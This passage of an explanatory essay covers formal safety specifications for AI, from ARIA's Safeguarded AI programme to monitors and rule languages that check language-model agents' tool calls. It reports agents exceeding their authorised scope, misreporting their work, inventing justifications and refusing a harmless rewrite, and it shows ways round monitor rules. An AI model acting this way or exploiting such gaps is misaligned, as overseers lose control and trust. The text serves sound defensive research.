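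A low failure rate isn't enough when users choose the inputs. A filter that misses one dangerous sequence in a million works well against random orders, but someone who finds that sequence can get it past the filter every time. The specification has to hold for every possible customer, including one who has studied the filter.

A buyer also needs to know that the proof applies to the machine in front of her. The proof describes a design, and a different chip or a hidden change to the software could make it irrelevant without any visible sign. The paper suggests hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis from May 2026, still lists this as an open problem: other organisations need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system they are using. (Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, is also one of the 2024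 paper's authors.)

### Every approach rests on assumptions

Critics also object more broadly that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't crash, even though such a proof would be worth a lot of money, which suggests that it is very hard to produce.

Dalrymple and colleagues summarise an ambitious proposal by two of the paper's 17 authors, Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. World models would follow provably from the laws of physics, and engineers would build large systems out of simple parts that each have their own proof, down to the sensors and memory chips. Supporters add that engineers can design new machines to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones.

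Designing for easy verification is more promising for a chip than for the people around it, such as care home residents, because their behaviour isn't designed. It also helps more with protecting a system than with protecting others from it. A programmer can prove that her agent's software has no memory errors, but to prove that the agent never crashes somebody else's server, she would need a model of every server it might contact, including undiscovered bugs.

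The paper replies more generally that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good argument for writing world models, because even a developer who relies on testing assumes that deployment will resemble the tests. But a written assumption can still be false, and the word "guaranteed" may encourage people to forget that.

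Imperfect theory can still save many lives. The paper reports that about 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers achieved this with approximate models and safety margins, without proving that a bridge would withstand every possible combination of traffic and wind.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that an AI system poses a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because the system needs to predict only the results of the plan it carries out, while a verifier's model has to cover everything the system might do.

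Small errors in the model also add up, as the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ showed for the tea robot. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step and the task takes 1,000 steps:

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A flawless proof therefore justifies only 37 percent confidence that the system will follow the rule. To reach 99 percent, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

Even the 37 percent figure assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most 0.001, given that the model has been right up to then. If 0.001 is only the overall error rate at each step, the share of error-free runs could be anywhere from zero, if every run contains exactly one error, to 99.9 percent, if all the errors fall in the same few runs.

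Shorter tasks help because the formula gives 99 percent over ten steps. The paper suggests deploying a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. But over a hundred ten-step tasks in a row, the figure falls back to 37 percent unless somebody corrects the model along the way.

### The pivot to software

Critics also doubted that AI would help build the necessary models in time, because the only systems able to do so might be extremely capable ones that are already dangerous. The paper answered that less dangerous systems could automate much of the work of proof. ARIA's experience since then supports this claim about proof, but it provides little evidence about building models of people or diseases.

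In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was meant to develop specialised AI systems for modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains why. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not find a suitable team for the £18 million award. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and later put the money into tools for modelling and proof.

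The new plan also had a different first application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in systems such as power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These connections once used dedicated wires but now run over the internet. He argued that the programme needed to make an impact sooner, and that developers get feedback much faster in information technology.

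Ammann gives another reason. The programme had hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, and this has become less likely. The first thesis had modelled the problem as a game in which two players each choose verified or ordinary AI. Under its assumptions, a player's payoffs were:

| Player's choice | The other chooses verified AI | The other chooses ordinary AI |
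|---|---|---|
| Verified AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Verified AI is the better choice for a player only if they expect the other player to choose it too. Better cyber defences don't require that kind of agreement, because an organisation that installs a secure firewall benefits whatever its competitors do.

Cybersecurity is also a much easier subject for formal specification. A rule for the firewall might be:

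`G (forwards(p) → authentic(p))`

The firewall forwards a data packet *p* only if the packet carries a valid signature from an approved sender. The system has a clear boundary, and nobody has to define harm. But the rule also allows packets that an attacker signs with a stolen key, and a firewall that blocks every packet satisfies the rule.

ARIA doesn't say that it moved to software because physical harm was too hard to specify. As the tools mature, Ammann wants to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices, and her longer list of possible applications includes robots in human environments. Her thesis also keeps the idea of limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. But demonstrations with firewalls will hardly test the original claim that people can specify safety in the real world.

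Ammann writes that as AI makes proof easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Nobody needs to read the proofs if a small, trusted program checks them, but someone must read the specification and the world model, a bottleneck much like the one Galois had predicted. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks.

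Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, according to ARIA. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. On 4 September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for cybersecurity projects, with a first deadline of 31 October. Teams will use AI to build security-critical software and prove its key properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified system. If an attack succeeds while the proof still holds, the specification or its assumptions left something out.

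## Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent does whatever its user asks, unlike a firewall, which has one job. It acts by calling software tools that might read email, run code or send money. Since 2025, researchers have written several formal rule languages for these agents, and Amazon sells a product that enforces such rules.

A monitor sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against the rules before the call takes effect. Checking here makes sense because, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out, an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls. Most of these rules don't need a world model, because nobody tries to prove in advance what the agent will do. However, a rule can refer only to things the monitor can read.

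### One complete rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their rules is for an agent that can make bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is that the agent is about to make a transfer. The condition is that the recipient is not a family member (`!` means "not"). If both apply, the monitor pauses the agent and asks the user whether to go ahead. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or make the language model re-examine its plan. In the notation used for the tea robot, this rule is roughly:

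`G ((transfer ∧ ¬to_family) → user_approves)`

Most of the difficulty is in writing the short program `is_to_family_member`. If the user says "send $100 to Bob", the program must distinguish the user's son from a new colleague also called Bob.

Wang and his co-authors tested their rules on three kinds of agent. For agents that write and run code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote the rules from the descriptions of those risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 percent. The paper's headline figure of "over 90%" matches these results only if we exclude two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the fault the instruction asked for. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless.

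In tests with a robot arm, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without the rules, the agent completed up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent with the rules in place. One rule alone prevented 96 of the hazards. It forbids pouring liquid into or onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant but can't pour water on a laptop. This is a good conservative rule, but a robot that serves tea would need cups on the list, and could then pour tea into a full cup.

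The rules for self-driving cars prevented violations in all eight test scenarios, compared with five for the rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote. For the robot arm, o1's rules caught 71 percent of the hazards. One rule did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine, and another, meant to prevent unsafe pouring, banned all pouring. Newer models write better specifications for short programs, but the term "unsafe pouring" would be vague for them too.

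### Limits on single calls

Companies originally used Cedar, a policy language from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, to control what people and programs may do with company data. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could use Cedar for agents. Customers can write a rule in English, and the product converts it to Cedar. A gateway outside the agent's code then checks every tool request against the rules.

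Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example for a refund tool. In simplified form:

```
permit process_refund
when role == "refund-agent" && amount < 200
```

According to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The rules can't contain loops and their order doesn't matter, which makes them quick to check and fairly easy to audit.

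But this rule applies to each request separately. It blocks a refund of $1,000 but allows six refunds of $190 to the same customer, a total of $1,140, unless somebody also supplies a running total. *VIGIL* (2026) argues that rules for agents need to cover a whole run, including what the tools returned, how the arguments of different calls relate, and the order of the calls.

### Rules about order

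Temporal logic can express such rules, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it the dominant specification language in this field. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use it for written company procedures. One of their examples is a travel manual, which requires an agent to check the distance before booking and forbids flights under 500 km. For each route, this becomes:

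`¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance`
`G (distance_small → G ¬book_flight)`
`F (train_booked ∨ flight_booked)`

`W` ("weak until") means that the agent must not book until it has checked the distance, and must never book if it never checks. An agent that does nothing satisfies the first two formulas, so the third requires a successful booking.

MENTOR treats these formulas as a game between the agent and its surroundings, much as the check of the robot stop rule does. It blocks any call that would make a violation unavoidable. It also suggests a next step, because an agent that gets only refusals may keep trying the same blocked calls.

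The manual allows business class only for urgent trips, and unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason. A predicate such as `urgent` must therefore depend on evidence beyond what the agent writes. MENTOR uses a separate language model to turn the user's request and some tool outputs into true-or-false statements, which makes that model part of the trust base.

Language models also translate the manual into formulas, test them on sample runs and correct them. Anand and colleagues state that agreement on these tests doesn't prove the formulas capture every requirement. They tested the system in eight domains and report that it raised small open models' compliance above that of unguarded commercial models.

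Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, compared several ways of guarding an agent. Their own system, Agent-C, checks each proposed call against rules about order, arguments and stored data. They used 115 customer-service tasks in an online shop, with a language model playing the customer, and added 17 tasks with a hostile customer. Some of the results, in percent, were:

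| Agent | Guard | Obeys policy | Obeys policy and completes task | Does harm, hostile customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 | 76.5 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 0 |

Agent-C refuses any call that breaks its formulas, so the increase in completed tasks is better evidence than the scores of 100 that the guard is useful. On a second set of tasks, for an airline, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C with the same Qwen model.

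Full conformance also depends on the formulas being right. The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and his co-authors call this a faithful translation:

`payment_method_same(order, payment) ∨ contains(payment, "gift_card")`

The second part accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as fully compliant unless another check blocks it.

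These systems are hard to rank overall. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that AgentSpec and similar systems each came with their own benchmark, and that researchers tested most of them against attacks, which aren't the only cause of damage.

### Files outside the project folder

Suppose an agent is helping someone write a report, and she wants it to leave the rest of her computer alone. Her rule is "never delete a file outside the project folder":

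`G (delete(f) → f ∈ project)`

Agent-C can express a very similar rule, `Forall(rm(path = p), p != "/root")`, which forbids an agent from running the deletion command `rm` on `/root`.

Checking the folder rule takes some care. The path `project/../photos/cat.jpg` starts with the right folder, but `..` means "go up one level", so the file is somewhere else. The monitor also has to recognise every way of deleting a file. A check that searches an agent's code for `rm` misses a Python program that calls `os.unlink`. It is safer to have the operating system deny the agent write access outside the folder, because then no list of deletion commands is needed. These problems have known solutions, and two engineers with a complete log would normally agree on whether the agent had broken the rule.

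"Never destroy work someone needs" fits on one line too:

`G (destroys(w) → ¬needed(w))`

But no tool call has an argument for whether somebody needs a file. The file `draft_old.docx` might be rubbish or the only copy of a chapter, and its owner might not find out which until next month. The folder is only a proxy:

| File that the agent deletes | Folder rule | Does someone need it? |
|---|---|---|
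| Temporary file outside the folder | Forbids it | No |
| Family photos outside the folder | Forbids it | Yes |
| Temporary file inside the folder | Allows it | No |
| Only copy of a chapter inside the folder | Allows it | Yes |

The user could also require a backup before every deletion, as Weld and Etzioni did in 1994. That would protect the chapter without a definition of "needed", as long as the agent can't delete the backup too.

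An agent can destroy a file from outside the folder without breaking the folder rule at any step:

1. It moves `thesis.docx` from the Documents folder to the project folder, so that it can quote from it. Moving a file isn't deleting it.
2. It finishes the report and tidies up by deleting everything in the project folder except the report.

A temporal rule can close this gap by forbidding the agent to delete any file that it has moved in:

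`G (moved_in(f) → G ¬delete(f))`

The agent could still erase the thesis by copying an empty file over it, which counts as a write rather than a deletion. If the project folder synchronises with a colleague's laptop, deleting a file from the folder may also delete her copy, even though none of the agent's calls refer to the laptop.

It would be better to have one rule about the result than a rule about calls for each of these cases. The rule would be that every file outside the folder at the start must stay where it is, unchanged, which covers moving, deleting and overwriting. But to enforce this rule before a call breaks it, the monitor has to predict what each call will do to the disk, so it needs a small world model after all. It also has to distinguish the agent's changes from the user's own, or it will raise an alarm whenever she edits her thesis.

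### What "authorised scope" would have to contain

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little supervision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. AI agents had already exceeded their permitted limits in several incidents that year.

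A formal rule could require a grant of permission for everything the agent does:

`G (does(a) → ∃ g: valid(g) ∧ covers(g, a))`

Whenever the agent takes an action *a*, there must be a valid grant *g* that covers it. To make this precise, a developer would have to settle at least the following:

- who can give permission, so that a sentence in an email the agent reads doesn't count as an order
- which tools, files, machines and accounts the grant includes, and up to what amount
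- which task it is for, and when it expires
- whether the agent may pass its permission on to other agents
- what the agent may do about things that it discovers along the way
- what it must do when it isn't sure whether the grant covers an action

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google, automates part of this. An agent may send money if the user asks it to refund whoever paid her last week, but not if she asks it to summarize her inbox. Sapien therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request. That model reads only the request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email can't influence the policy. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list last week's transactions first, and then to send money only to a person and in an amount that appear on the list.

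Tiffany and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, and calculated whether each policy would still allow the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95 percent of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85 percent on another with longer tasks. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many attacks on the longer tasks. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with a policy as without one.

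In general, no policy allows only appropriate actions. If a user asks an agent to delete a file but names the wrong one, the policy will allow the deletion. If the request is vague, the policy will be broad and may allow harmful tool calls.

The hardest part of the formula is `covers`. Suppose the user writes "tidy up the project before Friday's review". This probably covers renaming files, but it may or may not cover deleting old drafts or emailing a co-author to ask which draft is current. If a task takes 200 calls and one in ten is doubtful, an agent that asks about every doubtful call will send the user 20 questions, and the user may start approving calls without reading the questions. An agent that never asks has to guess what the request covers. According to Digital Trends, GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence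 against staying within scope.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done. Accurate disclosure needs a separate rule, since an agent can stay within scope and still lie about what it did. In simple cases this rule is easier to check, because a monitor can compare the agent's report with the log. If the agent writes that it ran the tests, the log should contain a call that ran them.

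### Leaving the rules in ordinary language

A developer could instead write the rules in English and rely on a capable model to interpret them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such specifications near the bottom of their scale, because their meaning depends on how a black-box system interprets them.

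The case for this approach is still strong. A good model can often recognise that `draft_old.docx` looks like the only copy of a chapter, even though nobody wrote a predicate for that. It can also consider the purpose of a rule, so protecting a laptop doesn't require a ban on all pouring. The same document can cover medical advice, fiction and file management, and users can read it. It can also include absolute prohibitions, such as red lines.

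In *ToolGuardian* (2026), a language model with the complete written policy classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, and so did a set of formal rules. The test was very small, and the researchers had designed the scenarios and the rules together. But in a study by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a shop's refund policy in its instructions and still tried to send the money to the wrong account when a customer insisted. Newer models may be harder to pressure, but a written instruction still doesn't block a tool call.

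A specification's wording can also be contradictory or ambiguous. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these problems by generating over 300,000 requests that each bring two reasonable values into conflict. In one, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

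Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. A majority of the judges found that all five answers violated the spec for 1.1 percent of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1 percent of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

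Some of these cases revealed conflicts in the document. Under its principles, models should assume that users have good intentions, but also avoid giving dangerous help. If a request could come from a researcher or a criminal, a model may break one principle by answering and the other by refusing. The document can also be too loose. When a user wanted to build weapons for self-defence, some models only refused and others also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and the judges accepted all of these answers.

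The judges often disagreed as well. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48 percent, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found one in about 36 percent. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini cited a principle that lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's interests, while Claude cited one that lets users transform their own material.

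These percentages don't show how often the Model Spec causes trouble in ordinary use, since the researchers looked for hard cases. The judges were language models, so some of the disagreement may come from them and not from the text. But Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and attributed most of them to different interpretations, not to carelessness.

### What an outsider can check

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an agent followed its rules, and the company gives her the rules and a complete log.

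| Specification | What she can check | What she has to judge or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for single calls, as in Cedar | Whether each call obeyed it | Whether harmless calls add up to damage |
| Temporal formula, as in MENTOR | Whether the whole run obeyed it | Whether a model labelled the tool outputs correctly |
| Policy for one task, as in Sapien | Whether the run fitted it, and which attacks it allows | Whether it matches what the user meant |
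| Model Spec or constitution | What the developer claims to want | What the words require in this case |

Checking whether an agent followed a procedure requires a log of its tool calls as well as a set of rules. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of an agent that gave the same final answer but made different tool calls, so someone who sees only the answer can't tell whether the agent followed the procedure.

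For many formal rules, a program can also determine whether any run could satisfy two of them at once. Zhang and colleagues had to generate hundreds of thousands of requests to find conflicts in the Model Spec, and they can't know how many they missed. But the regulator can read the Model Spec without training in logic, and would probably notice an important omission sooner than in formal rules.

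Developers can combine the two approaches by letting a language model judge a single predicate and leaving the rest to a formula. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found language models very effective at labelling individual statements about a run, while a program can track temporal conditions such as "always" and "before". Sapien uses a language model for questions such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A regulator could ask several models the same question. If their answers differ, the regulator at least knows which predicate needs a better definition.
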